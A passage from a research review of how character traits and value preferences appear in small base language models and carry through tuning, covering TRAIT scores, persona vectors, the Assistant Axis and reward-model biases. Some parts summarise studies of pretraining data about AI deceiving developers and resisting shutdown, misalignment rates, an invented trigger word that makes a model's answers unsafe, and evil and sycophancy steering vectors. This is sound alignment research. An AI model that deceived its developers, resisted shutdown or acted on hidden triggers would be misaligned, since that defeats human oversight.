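| Psychopathy | 12 (1–20) | 17 (6–32) | 46 (35–64) | 48 (37–57) | 60 (53–67) |

All five models favoured open, conscientious and emotionally stable answers under every template. These preferences are among the clearest patterns that any test has found in small base models. Mistral 7B chose the conscientious answer 86% of the time, although its questionnaire answers had reliabilities close to zero in the study with 1,250 simulated respondents.

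Differences in ability could also explain these scores. Conscientious advice is usually good and psychopathic advice is usually terrible, so a model that can tell good advice from bad will score high on conscientiousness and low on psychopathy. Lee and colleagues compared the trait scores of eight base and tuned models with their results on standard ability tests. For agreeableness, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism and narcissism, the correlation with some of those tests exceeded 0.9 in absolute value. OLMo 7B scored near 50 on most traits, perhaps only because it was worse at understanding the questions.

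Extraversion is a better test of disposition, since neither sociable nor solitary advice is generally right. The five base models' average extraversion scores ranged from 41 to 56. Changing the template moved Llama 3 8B's score by 27 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest averages.

Each of the five models has a tuned counterpart. Averaged over the five pairs and three templates, tuning raised conscientiousness from 76 to 87 and agreeableness from 63 to 72. It lowered psychopathy from 37 to 22, Machiavellianism from 34 to 21, narcissism from 35 to 18 and extraversion from 51 to 40. Lee and colleagues looked more closely at one series built on Llama 2 7B and found that supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the change and preference tuning added very little.

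Two of the shifts contradict the BFI results of Han and colleagues, whose tuned models scored higher on openness and lower on neuroticism. On TRAIT, average openness fell from 68 to 60, and neuroticism rose in four of the five pairs, although in Lee and colleagues' own summary of four pairs it fell slightly. Only the rise in agreeableness appears in both studies, so the effect of tuning on the Big Five depends partly on the test.

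### Small Big Five differences, larger ones on the Dark Triad

Tice and colleagues put a line such as "You are an artificial intelligence (AI) system" before each TRAIT question. In one example, a human then asks whether it is all right to destroy someone's business as payback. The answer options range from talking to the person to hacking their systems. The researchers scored the options by log-probability.

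The base models differed very little on the Big Five. On the Dark Triad, the model trained with good examples of AI behaviour scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than both the unfiltered model and the model trained with bad examples. The filtered model scored higher on the Dark Triad than the unfiltered model, and was also closer to chance on the Big Five.

The results appear only in charts, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain. The text also describes six versions of each prompt, while the captions describe eight. One caption lists a filtered model with bad examples as having the lowest Dark Triad scores, but the study includes no such model. This is probably a mistake for the filtered model with good examples, which would fit the text.

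The lower Dark Triad scores are more surprising, because the synthetic documents covered topics such as deceiving developers and resisting shutdown, not revenge on business rivals. Some of what the models learned from them seems to have carried over to ordinary wrongdoing. Most of the differences disappeared after tuning.

### What a score near 50% can mean

Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model scored near chance because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. On this view, a score near 50% means the model lacks a profile, since without expectations about the character in the prompt, it would not favor one kind of answer.

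Other kinds of model would also score about 50%. One might choose sociable advice at parties and solitary advice at work, and do so consistently. Another might always pick the same letter. Reversing the positions of the high and low answers separates these cases:

| How the model chooses | TRAIT score | Answers that change level when positions reverse |
|---|---|---|
| By content, high in half the situations | 50% | 0% |
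| At random | 50% | 50% |
| Always the same letter | 50% | 100% |

Lee and colleagues found this problem in tuned models. Under one of the three templates, 73.8% of the tuned Gemma 2B's answers changed level when the positions were reversed, more than random choice would produce. Many of those answers must have resulted from a bias toward certain letters. Neither study reports this figure for base models on TRAIT. It would show whether the filtered model had no preference or had preferences that cancelled out.

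A general lack of ability probably doesn't explain the filtered model's scores. After tuning, it did about as well as the unfiltered model on seven ability tests, averaging 0.48 against 0.49.

The researchers' explanation fits the misalignment results less well. If the filtered model had not learned how an AI should behave, its rates on those questions should also have been near chance, or 0.5. They were 0.309 and 0.217, further from 0.5 than the unfiltered model's. The filtered model may have answered as if the AI were an ordinary employee, who would usually be honest with an employer, while the unfiltered model had also learned from stories of rebellious machines. But then the filtered model should also have rejected revenge on a business rival, and it did so less often than the unfiltered model.

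### Expectations about AI or personality in general

One reading of the study is that text about AI shapes how a base model predicts "an AI system" will behave but leaves the model's general personality almost unchanged. The effect sizes support this reading, since the good examples cut the filtered model's misalignment rate by 86%, from 0.309 to 0.042, but hardly changed the Big Five scores. The reading also fits the persona selection model.

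TRAIT can detect large changes in the Big Five, so the small differences are not simply a fault of the test. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gave the test to a model that had learned an invented word tied to unsafe behaviour. The model takes a system prompt, which suggests it was tuned. It scored low on all three Dark Triad traits without the word. Adding the word to the system prompt raised all three almost to the maximum, lowered agreeableness and conscientiousness, and raised extraversion and neuroticism.

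Every TRAIT prompt in the base-model experiment named an AI, which weakens this interpretation. The small Big Five differences, too, therefore describe the AI character, and nobody measured the models' general personality. Repeating the questions with "You are a nurse" before them, or with nothing before them, would show whether the effect is general. It would be general if examples of good AI behaviour lowered a nurse's psychopathy score as much as an AI's, and specific to the AI character if they lowered only the AI's.

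Tice and colleagues also tried one other character. They added stories about a virtuous being with an invented name, then told the model it was that being. This model had a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered model. But it had also trained on filtered text, which lowers the rate by itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

The effect may also be narrower than a change in expectations about AI. The synthetic documents described the same situations as the article questions, and the textbook questions came from the same field. OpenAI tested this in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). It trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, using either the good or the bad examples, and then trained it to reason. On the original questions, the good examples still produced better scores. On most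 tests using realistic conversations, the two versions scored about the same, and on one the model trained on bad examples behaved better. These were tuned models, so the base versions could have differed more. Still, the result is a reason for caution about calling a preference on such questions a disposition.

### Llama 3 8B after more training on eleven kinds of text

Text about AI is a special case, and other subjects might affect the Big Five more. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) continued next-token training of the base version of Llama 3 8B on text from different fields, so the eleven resulting models are also base models. They trained each model on one to three collections, such as old books, court opinions, biomedical papers or company emails. They used samples of about 68.6 million tokens to keep the amounts equal.

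They then gave the models the 1,000-item Machine Personality Inventory, the test on which GPT-NeoX had scored close to 3 for every trait. The table shows the lowest and highest trait averages for the original model and five of the new ones, with the spread of answers (σ).

| Model | Added text | Trait averages | σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.07–3.33 | 1.32–1.44 |
| Health Advisor | Biomedical papers, Wikipedia | 3.02–3.46 | 1.36–1.52 |
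| Literary Classicist | Old books | 2.75–3.19 | 1.14–1.33 |
| Legal Analyst | Court opinions | 2.77–3.10 | 1.07–1.13 |
| Scientific Mathematician | Scientific papers, mathematics | 2.95–3.14 | 1.29–1.43 |
| Biomedical Expert | Biomedical papers, grant summaries | 3.03–3.13 | 1.46–1.58 |
| Random answers | | 3.00 | 1.41 |

The scores don't support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that training on a field gives a model a distinct and stable personality. If each trait has about 200 items, random answers would give averages within 0.2 of neutral 95% of the time. Of the 60 averages for the twelve models, 52 are within that range, compared with 57 expected by chance. The highest score, 3.46 for the Health Advisor's conscientiousness, is well outside it, but the original model already scored 3.25. The 0.21 difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

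Some of the spreads also suggest answer habits. If half the items are reverse-keyed, a model that always gives the second-highest rating has an average of 3 and a σ of 1. The Legal Analyst may have done something similar, since its σ is about 1.1 on all five traits.

The researchers often explain differences that are too small to need explaining. They attribute the Scientific Mathematician's agreeableness of 3.14 to the frequent "we" in mathematical writing, but the original model scored 3.07. They also report that more extraverted models did better on difficult questions, with correlations of 0.43 in science and 0.48 in social science. Neither correlation is statistically significant, since with twelve models it would have to reach about 0.58.

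Extraversion fell in all eleven models, from 3.33 in the original model to between 2.91 and 3.16. It fell whatever the added text was about, so the drop seems to come from further training in general, or from an unusually high score for the original model, rather than from a trait learned from a particular field.

The near-neutral scores also don't prove that Llama 3 8B has no preferences. On the inventory, the base model scored 3.14 for neuroticism, slightly on the anxious side of neutral. On TRAIT, it chose the neurotic answer only 19% to 24% of the time across all three templates. It clearly favoured calm advice over anxious advice, but this preference didn't show in its ratings of statements about itself.

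## Character traits inside the network during pretraining

Llama 3 8B favoured calm advice in one test but not when it rated statements about itself, so a tendency may show in some kinds of output and not others. Researchers can also look for traits inside the network, in the numbers it computes as it reads and writes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) found usable representations of three character traits in a small base model after about 0.2% of its pretraining. These representations show what the model can express. How much it displays a trait when nobody asks for it has to be measured separately, and the only trait with a published figure scored close to zero.

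### Directions, persona vectors and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, it has an activation for every token, which is a list of several thousand numbers. An activation can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. A direction in that space is another list of the same length, which gives the amount to move each number relative to the others. A trait has a direction if activations for text that shows the trait tend to lie further along that direction than activations for text that doesn't.

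To find such a direction, researchers have the model write some passages that show the trait and others that show its opposite. They average the activations at one layer over each group and subtract one average from the other:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average for passages with the trait, and h̄⁻ is the average for passages with the opposite trait. The difference v is a persona vector. Anything the two groups share, such as grammar or subject matter, mostly cancels out.

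Steering means adding the vector to the model's activations while it writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used this formula:

h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

The activation at the chosen layer is h, ‖v‖ is the length of the persona vector, μ is the average length of an activation at that layer, and c sets the strength. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as an average activation at every checkpoint. The researchers scale by μ because activation lengths change a lot early in training.

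In an invented example, each activation has three numbers. The average activation is (4, 1, 3) for evil passages and (1, 1, −1) for harmless ones, so v, the difference, is (3, 0, 4), with a length of 5. Its middle number is 0 because the two averages match there. If a typical activation has a length of 10 and c is 0.5, the push also has a length of 5, so it equals v and changes an activation of (2, 6, 1) to (5, 6, 5).

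Researchers compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In a space with 4,000 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine similarity within 0.05 of zero.

### Stories about Alex

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion tokens of training to the finished base model at about 6.1 trillion. They looked for four traits: evil (wanting to harm or manipulate people), sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous.

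Chen and colleagues developed the method for tuned models, using a system prompt to tell the model how to behave. Base models have not learned to follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues turned each instruction into a description of a character called Alex. In one description Alex aims to cause suffering, and in the opposite one he is "guided by a strong ethical compass". The model then completes an unfinished sentence, such as one that begins with Alex finding his neighbour's lost wallet.

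The researchers combined 20 situations with five descriptions to make 100 prompts for each trait. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only the coherent ones that showed the intended character.

They then tested each vector on 20 new situations with no description of Alex. The model wrote ten continuations of each, with and without steering, and they measured the vector's effect as the difference in average trait score between the steered and unsteered continuations. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model continued a sentence about Alex's business competitors by writing that he would produce things nobody else could. With the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them.

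### Three traits at 12.6 billion tokens, humour later

The table shows how much each vector raised the trait score when the researchers used it on the checkpoint it came from.

| Training tokens | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 and 8.4 billion | No vector | No vector | No vector | No vector |
| 12.6 billion | +9.7 | +12.1 | +16.9 | No vector |
| 29.4 billion | +20.4 | +17.5 | +11.8 | +2.0 |
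| 83.9 billion | +18.6 | +7.6 (not significant) | +25.6 | +5.3 |
| 415 billion | +15.6 | +42.5 | +27.1 | +4.7 |
| 2.97 trillion | +17.6 | +13.6 | +25.4 | +8.2 |
| 6.08 trillion (final) | +16.5 | +16.2 | +38.1 | +5.3 |

The researchers detected the earliest vectors within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The vectors could have existed earlier, because the method only works once a model can write coherent prose about an evil or sycophantic Alex. At the first two checkpoints, the text was either incoherent or didn't show the trait.

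The evil vector was about as strong at 29.4 billion tokens as at the end of pretraining, while the impolite vector kept getting stronger and the humorous vector stayed weak. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that evil is common online and simple to express, whereas humour takes skills the model was still learning. However, they steered towards humour with a strength of 0.3 and towards the other traits with 0.5, so the weaker steering may explain part of the gap.

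Results for single checkpoints are also noisy. The effect on sycophancy jumped from 7 points at 210 billion tokens to 42 at 415 billion, then fell to 14 by 2.97 trillion. Four of the 15 sycophancy results were not significant. The evidence that these traits appear early is convincing because neighbouring checkpoints show the same pattern, but exactly how each trait grows is much less certain.

### Random vectors, shuffled labels and other kinds of text

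Adding a vector half as long as the activation might change the text regardless of the vector's direction. To check this, the researchers steered with two kinds of control: random vectors of the same length, and vectors built from the original passages after randomly swapping the labels "trait" and "opposite". They made three versions of each control for five checkpoints. The controls had little effect, and the real vectors' effects were three to ten times as large.

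The scores depend on the judge, but the judge seems adequate for large differences. When people compared a passage that GPT-4.1-mini scored below 20 with one it scored above 70, they agreed with it 91% of the time. Selecting the passages with a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced nearly the same vectors, with cosines of at least 0.93.

It is harder to tell whose trait the vector represents. In one steered continuation, the narrator is only describing an evil character when he calls Alex a perfect psychopath with no conscience. The vector may therefore represent the kind of person the text is about, who may differ from the kind of writer the model is imitating.

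For the evil trait, Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted vectors from dialogues, in which the model wrote Alex's lines, and from short stories about unnamed people. The vectors from the three kinds of text had pairwise cosine similarities below 0.5, but when the researchers tested each vector on each kind of text, eight of the nine combinations significantly raised the evil score. The exception was the dialogue vector applied to stories, which raised the score by 3.7 points (p = 0.064). The model's representation of evil therefore extends across kinds of text, though its exact direction depends on the kind used to find it.

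Its content also changed during training. The researchers sorted the evil passages by motive and found that harm for its own sake became more common early on, while harm in the name of an ideal stayed rare.

### Early vectors in the tuned model

The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, which is far above chance but still an angle of about 73 degrees. The similarity rose steadily during training.

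Moskvoretskii and colleagues then used vectors from the base checkpoints to steer the finished tuned model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct.

| Vector taken from | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 billion tokens | +0.1 | +4.7 | +0.8 (not significant) | No vector |
| 415 billion | +2.1 | +7.2 | +1.2 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| 2.97 trillion | +4.8 | +11.1 | +6.3 | +1.3 |
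| 6.08 trillion | +11.3 | +7.1 | +9.6 | +1.2 |

They concluded that tuning inherits directions formed in pretraining instead of building new ones, as the persona selection model implies. The evidence is good for vectors from the finished base model, though the effect on humour is tiny. Among the earliest vectors, only the one for sycophancy provides real support. The first evil vector had a statistically significant effect on the tuned model, but of only 0.09 points on a 100-point scale. No impolite vector had a significant effect until almost halfway through pretraining.

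The researchers also steered the model after each stage of tuning. The next table uses the vectors from the finished base model.

| Trait | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | +24.0 | +12.6 | +11.3 |
| Sycophantic | +9.8 | +7.7 | +7.1 |
| Impolite | +20.0 | +10.3 | +9.6 |
| Humorous | +6.4 | +3.2 | +1.2 |

Most of the suppression in this experiment came from preference training, which roughly halved the effect on three traits and reduced it on the fourth. Reinforcement learning changed the effect little, except on humour.

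Vectors extracted from the tuned models show the same drop for every trait except impoliteness, where the effect rose from 2.5 points after supervised fine-tuning to 17.8 after preference training. The researchers attribute the 2.5-point effect to the polite examples used in fine-tuning. But the base model's vector moved the same fine-tuned model by 20 points when applied more strongly and at a different layer, so the result for impoliteness depends heavily on the settings.

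These figures measure how easily a push makes a model evil or rude. A model could become harder to push without becoming more polite in ordinary use.

### The same test on Apertus-8B

Apertus-8B is a multilingual model with a different training mix, and its developers also released checkpoints. The earliest is from 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of pretraining, which is too late to test the 0.22% figure. At that checkpoint, the evil and impolite vectors already raised scores by 10.9 and 22.9 points. The sycophancy vector first had a significant effect at 630 billion tokens.

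The replication gives weaker support to the idea that a direction persists from early in pretraining. The evil vector from the checkpoint at 210 billion tokens raised the score by 10.9 points in that checkpoint but by only 2.8 in the finished base model, which was not significant. At the same strength, the finished model's own evil vector raised the score by 14.0 points. The early sycophantic vector transferred better, raising the score in the finished model by 16.1 points, compared with 26.3 for the finished model's own vector.

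In the tuned version of Apertus, the final base vectors raised sycophancy and impoliteness by almost 30 points each, but evil by only 4.5. Tuning apparently made the evil trait much harder to bring out.

### The Assistant Axis in two large base models

The evil vector comes from text about a character in a story. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) came closer to a model's description of itself. They had tuned models answer questions in up to 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and as their usual selves. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the usual self minus the average for the roles. Steering along it makes a tuned model hold more firmly to its identity as an assistant, and steering the other way makes it more willing to adopt another identity.

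To see what this axis meant before tuning, they took it from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. Neither model is small, so the results may not apply to models a tenth of their size.

The base models continued five first-person openings, including "My job is to", "I exist to" and "I would describe myself as". Each model generated 400 continuations per opening at each strength, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted them into categories. These openings suit a base model because they don't require it to rate itself and don't identify the speaker.

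When the researchers steered towards the Assistant, the speakers more often had supportive or professional jobs, such as therapist or consultant, and less often had a religious or spiritual purpose. They also described themselves more often as friendly, kind or helpful. Words for extraversion and neuroticism became less common in Gemma, and words for openness became less common in Llama.

Lu and colleagues infer that the Assistant inherits much of its character from helpful human types already in the base model, and that tuning later adds the idea of being an AI. The shift towards helpful people in both models supports this. The changes in the Big Five are weaker evidence. The judge recorded at most three traits per continuation, so a speaker who lists "friendly" and "kind" has less room for "creative", and openness can fall just because agreeableness has risen. The categories were also loose,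 with "lazy" and "selfish" counted under neuroticism. Lu and colleagues also report no comparison with a random direction, whereas the study of Olmo included one.

A second comparison in the same work suggests that base and tuned Gemma represent roles in nearly the same way. The activations for each role had a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the two versions, and the main direction along which roles differ had a similarity of 0.93. But both sets of activations came from text that the tuned model had written. The base model could recognise a consultant or a bard in that text without tending to write as one.

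### What the models do without steering

The finished Olmo 3 base model could easily write Alex as evil but almost never did so unprompted. Without steering or a description of Alex's character, its average evil score was 1.6 out of 100. The average was 1.5 when it completed sentences about Alex, 1.3 in dialogues and 1.9 in stories. With DeepSeek as the judge, the overall average was 1.8. When the prompt described Alex as evil or good, 72% of the pairs of continuations passed the filter for showing the intended character.

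Steering affected some continuations much more than others. The vector raised the average evil score on sentences about Alex from 1.5 to 12.7, and the change had a standard deviation of 26.5. These figures are consistent with most continuations staying harmless and a few turning very dark. For example, if 13% of the steered continuations scored 85 and the rest scored 2, the average would be 12.8 and the standard deviation about 28.

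Moskvoretskii and colleagues don't give the unsteered scores for the other three traits, but we can infer something about sycophancy from the controls. Random and shuffled vectors usually lowered the sycophancy score, which is possible only if it started above zero. So the base model probably wrote a somewhat sycophantic Alex by default. This is not yet evidence of a disposition, because many people would be sycophantic in some of these situations, such as one in which Alex's manager asks whether a new process is an improvement when it clearly isn't.

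Other behaviours show the same gap between having a representation and using it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed misleading hints in 18% of cases. Adding a direction taken from its fine-tuned version raised the rate to 87%, while a random direction left it at 18%. Even a direction obtained by putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the prompt raised the rate to 53%. A small base model can therefore have the internal mechanism for a strong tendency but show little of that tendency until something activates the mechanism.

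A base model can also represent a behaviour that steering fails to produce in it. Some tuned models stop partway through a problem and go back to try another approach. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that steering along a direction found in a base model's activations triggered this behaviour in the reasoning-tuned version but not in the base model itself.

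The closest evidence for the Big Five comes from a large tuned model. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a questionnaire as 406 fictional characters, then found directions that predicted the characters' scores. The directions separated adjectives for high and low levels of each trait, so they worked well for detection. Steering along the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose from a list, but a character description in the prompt cancelled this effect entirely. The researchers also saw little change in the model's open-ended writing, so a direction that tracks a trait accurately may still have little influence on what a model writes.

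Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, measured models' default preferences without steering, using Marks and colleagues' coin toss with one harmless and one harmful task. Nguyen tested 13 pairs of base and tuned models, seven of them small, and swapped the order of the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each so that a bias toward "heads" would cancel out. The score is the probability of the harmless result minus that of the harmful one.

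The base models scored near zero at every size, except for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, which showed a mild preference. Most tuned models favoured the harmless task, with scores from 0.08 to 0.66 in six models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct developed the preference during preference training. A related reasoning model, Olmo 3 32B Think, never developed it, and its preference data were ranked by the quality of reasoning instead of an assistant's conduct. The qualities rewarded in preference training therefore seem to matter more than the training method.

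The base models' near-zero scores rule out a preference strong enough to distort their predictions of a chance event. A weaker preference could still affect which characters a base model writes about and how those characters behave, but a coin toss would not reveal it.

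## Preferences that pass from base models to the models built on them

Even a weak preference in a base model might affect the models that developers build on it. If two base models have different, stable preferences, the models built on them should still differ after the same further training. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found such a difference between models built on Llama and on Gemma, without using a questionnaire. Research on stated opinions seems to suggest the opposite, since a short round of fine-tuning can rewrite them.

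### What a reward model scores

A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output a single number, which rates a response to a prompt. It learns from pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one to the other. The usual formula turns the two scores, r(A) and r(B), into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance, and a one-point lead gives it a 73% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to give the preferred responses higher scores. Developers then use the reward model to train a chatbot, so a bias in the scores can affect what the chatbot writes.

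Developers usually build a reward model from an existing tuned model, so it can inherit tendencies from both pretraining and the first round of tuning.

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can have it score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question. In earlier work, Christian and four of the same colleagues used the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. The same developer used the same preference data to build a reward model on Llama, which scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

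### Agency and communion in ten reward models

The researchers measured this difference using two dimensions from psychology, each with a dictionary of words that experts had compiled and validated. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals and includes words such as "success", "skills" and "capability". Communion covers relationships with others and includes words such as "love", "friends" and "family".

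The researchers tested ten reward models from a public leaderboard, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. They worded the question about the best thing in 27 ways, combining three adjectives, three endings (such as "of all time") and three ways of requesting one word. They also worded a question about the worst thing in 27 ways. For each question, they ranked the dictionary words by score and took the median rank of each category.

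When ranking words for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed for the worst thing. The effects were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations).

The reversal works like a reverse-keyed item. If Llama-based models always gave agency words high scores, they would have ranked those words higher for both kinds of question. With a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, the difference reversed for words about care but kept the same direction for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity. Those last three results could therefore come from a tendency to score certain words high or low regardless of the question.

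Llama-based models also favored agency only relative to Gemma-based models, as communion words outnumbered agency words in both groups. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Model size may also have contributed to the difference, because three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based models had more than 8 billion.

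### The same difference in two small base models

Christian and colleagues then put the same 54 questions to the models underlying the reward models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, in both base and tuned versions. They compared the log-probabilities of 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. The base versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal when asked for the worst thing.

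This is better evidence of a stable leaning in small base models than most questionnaires have provided, because the question had no rating scale or lettered options and the answers changed direction when its meaning did. But the 54 wordings are close variants of one question, and the statistical test treated them as the sample. The test therefore shows that two particular networks differ reliably on that question. It doesn't show whether they would differ in stories or advice.

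### How log-probabilities give an implicit reward

The researchers also compared the models through a formula from reinforcement learning. Developers usually train a chatbot to earn a high reward without moving too far from the model they started with. In theory, the best solution is:

π₂(y | x) = π₁(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of answer y to prompt x before and after training, r is the reward, β sets the penalty for moving away, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

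r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer, so the log ratio alone determines their ranking. The calculation works for any two models with comparable vocabularies, even if neither came from the other, so researchers can calculate what reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

Very rare tokens cause a problem, because a tiny probability can produce a huge ratio. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities, p and q:

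score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, its log ratio is 6.9 but its weighted score is only 0.0000035. If another token goes from 10% to 50%, its log ratio is 1.6 and its weighted score is 0.48.

In the comparison from the tuned Gemma 2 2B to the tuned Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of all tokens, and "Love" scored lower than every token except a formatting mark. When the researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of tuned Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with tuned Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion), "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, with the size of the Llama model.

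Larger models might simply be more certain of one answer. The score for "Freedom" against the same 3-billion-parameter Llama was 0.50 with the smallest Gemma, 0.83 with the middle one and 1.29 with the largest. If Llama gave "Freedom" a probability of 40%, these scores would mean the three Gemma models gave it about 4%, 0.7% and 0.06%. The score more than doubles, although all three would rarely answer "Freedom". The comparison also used only one question and only tuned models, so it can't show that the difference grows with size in base models.

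### How much preference data it took to shrink the gap

For a controlled test, the researchers trained their own reward models from the tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models in agency and communion was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. The models had moved towards each other, with the Gemma-based one raising its scores for words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one for words such as "families".

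They also used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and offsetting the original gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. That figure may not apply to other models. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based one remained even with the largest amount of data. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their training method was designed to preserve the original model's ability to generate text, which may have protected its preferences.

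Both starting models were already tuned, so the experiment shows that preferences persist through reward training, but not that they began in pretraining. The claim that they began in pretraining depends on the separate finding that the base versions differ in the same way. Training reward models directly from the base versions would test that claim better.

### Swapping the tuning data between base models

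Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and finetuning by tuning two pretrained models, each separately on its own instruction data and on the other's. The models were OLMo 7B and T5 11B. T5, like BERT, learned to fill gaps in text. They repeated each combination with three random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate.

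The tuned models' bias patterns grouped more clearly by pretrained model than by instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned on two shared datasets. Before tuning, however, the pretrained models showed almost none of the three biases in the table (0 means no bias).

| Bias | OLMo, pretrained | OLMo, tuned | T5, pretrained | T5, tuned |
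|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring a certain outcome | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by believability | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Judging invalid arguments by believability | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

A base model can therefore influence how its tuned versions behave without showing the same behaviour itself. Itzhak and colleagues call this hidden influence a latent bias. But it need not resemble a preference. Two networks with different designs and abilities might make different errors after the same tuning, and those errors would also group by pretrained model.

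*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion using a model of polite speech that weighs a speaker's competing goals. The language models' trade-offs between these goals shifted most early in tuning, but the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the feedback dataset or the training method.

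Stereotypes persist through tuning even more clearly. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities of paired sentences, such as one calling Italians lazy and one calling them diligent. In OLMo 2 1B, most of the bias appeared within the first 7% of pretraining, and the overall level then stayed fairly stable through tuning. In models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from three families, stereotypes were strongest for gender, followed by profession and race, in both the base and tuned versions.

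Chance also affects scores on narrow categories. Among ten base models with 410 million parameters that differed only in random seed, overall bias on one test ranged over about 4 percentage points, while bias on stereotypes about physical appearance ranged over 19. A difference between two base models on one narrow scale may therefore be due to chance, although this is less likely for agency and communion, where results were consistent across Llama and Gemma sizes.

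### Stances that fine-tuning rewrites

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked opinions instead of word rankings. They started with four small base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion). At intervals during tuning, each model wrote five answers to each of 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic.

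Supervised fine-tuning changed the stances quickly, and the direction depended on the data. After training on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the 3-billion-parameter Llama's neutral share on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. After training on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, its neutral share barely changed, but its support rose by 15 points.

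The datasets had leanings similar to those of the models trained on them. Among their examples on these topics, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. In a sample of WildChat's neutral examples, 62% were refusals, so part of the apparent change in values is a tendency to decline to answer.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training usually changes little, because the preferred and rejected responses in common datasets express similar values. But their figures are less uniform. With one common dataset, a method called SimPO raised support for climate action by 27 points, a larger increase than Alpaca had produced in support for immigration.

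When researchers made the preferred and rejected responses take opposite sides, direct preference optimization could nearly reverse a model's stance. On abortion, it raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama's support by 84 points in one run and its opposition by 90 in another. Training can therefore shift a small model's stance to almost any position if the data give a clear enough signal.

### Base models that chose the first option

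Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) also started from base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo 2 7B) in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They used survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. The models had to choose a numbered option.

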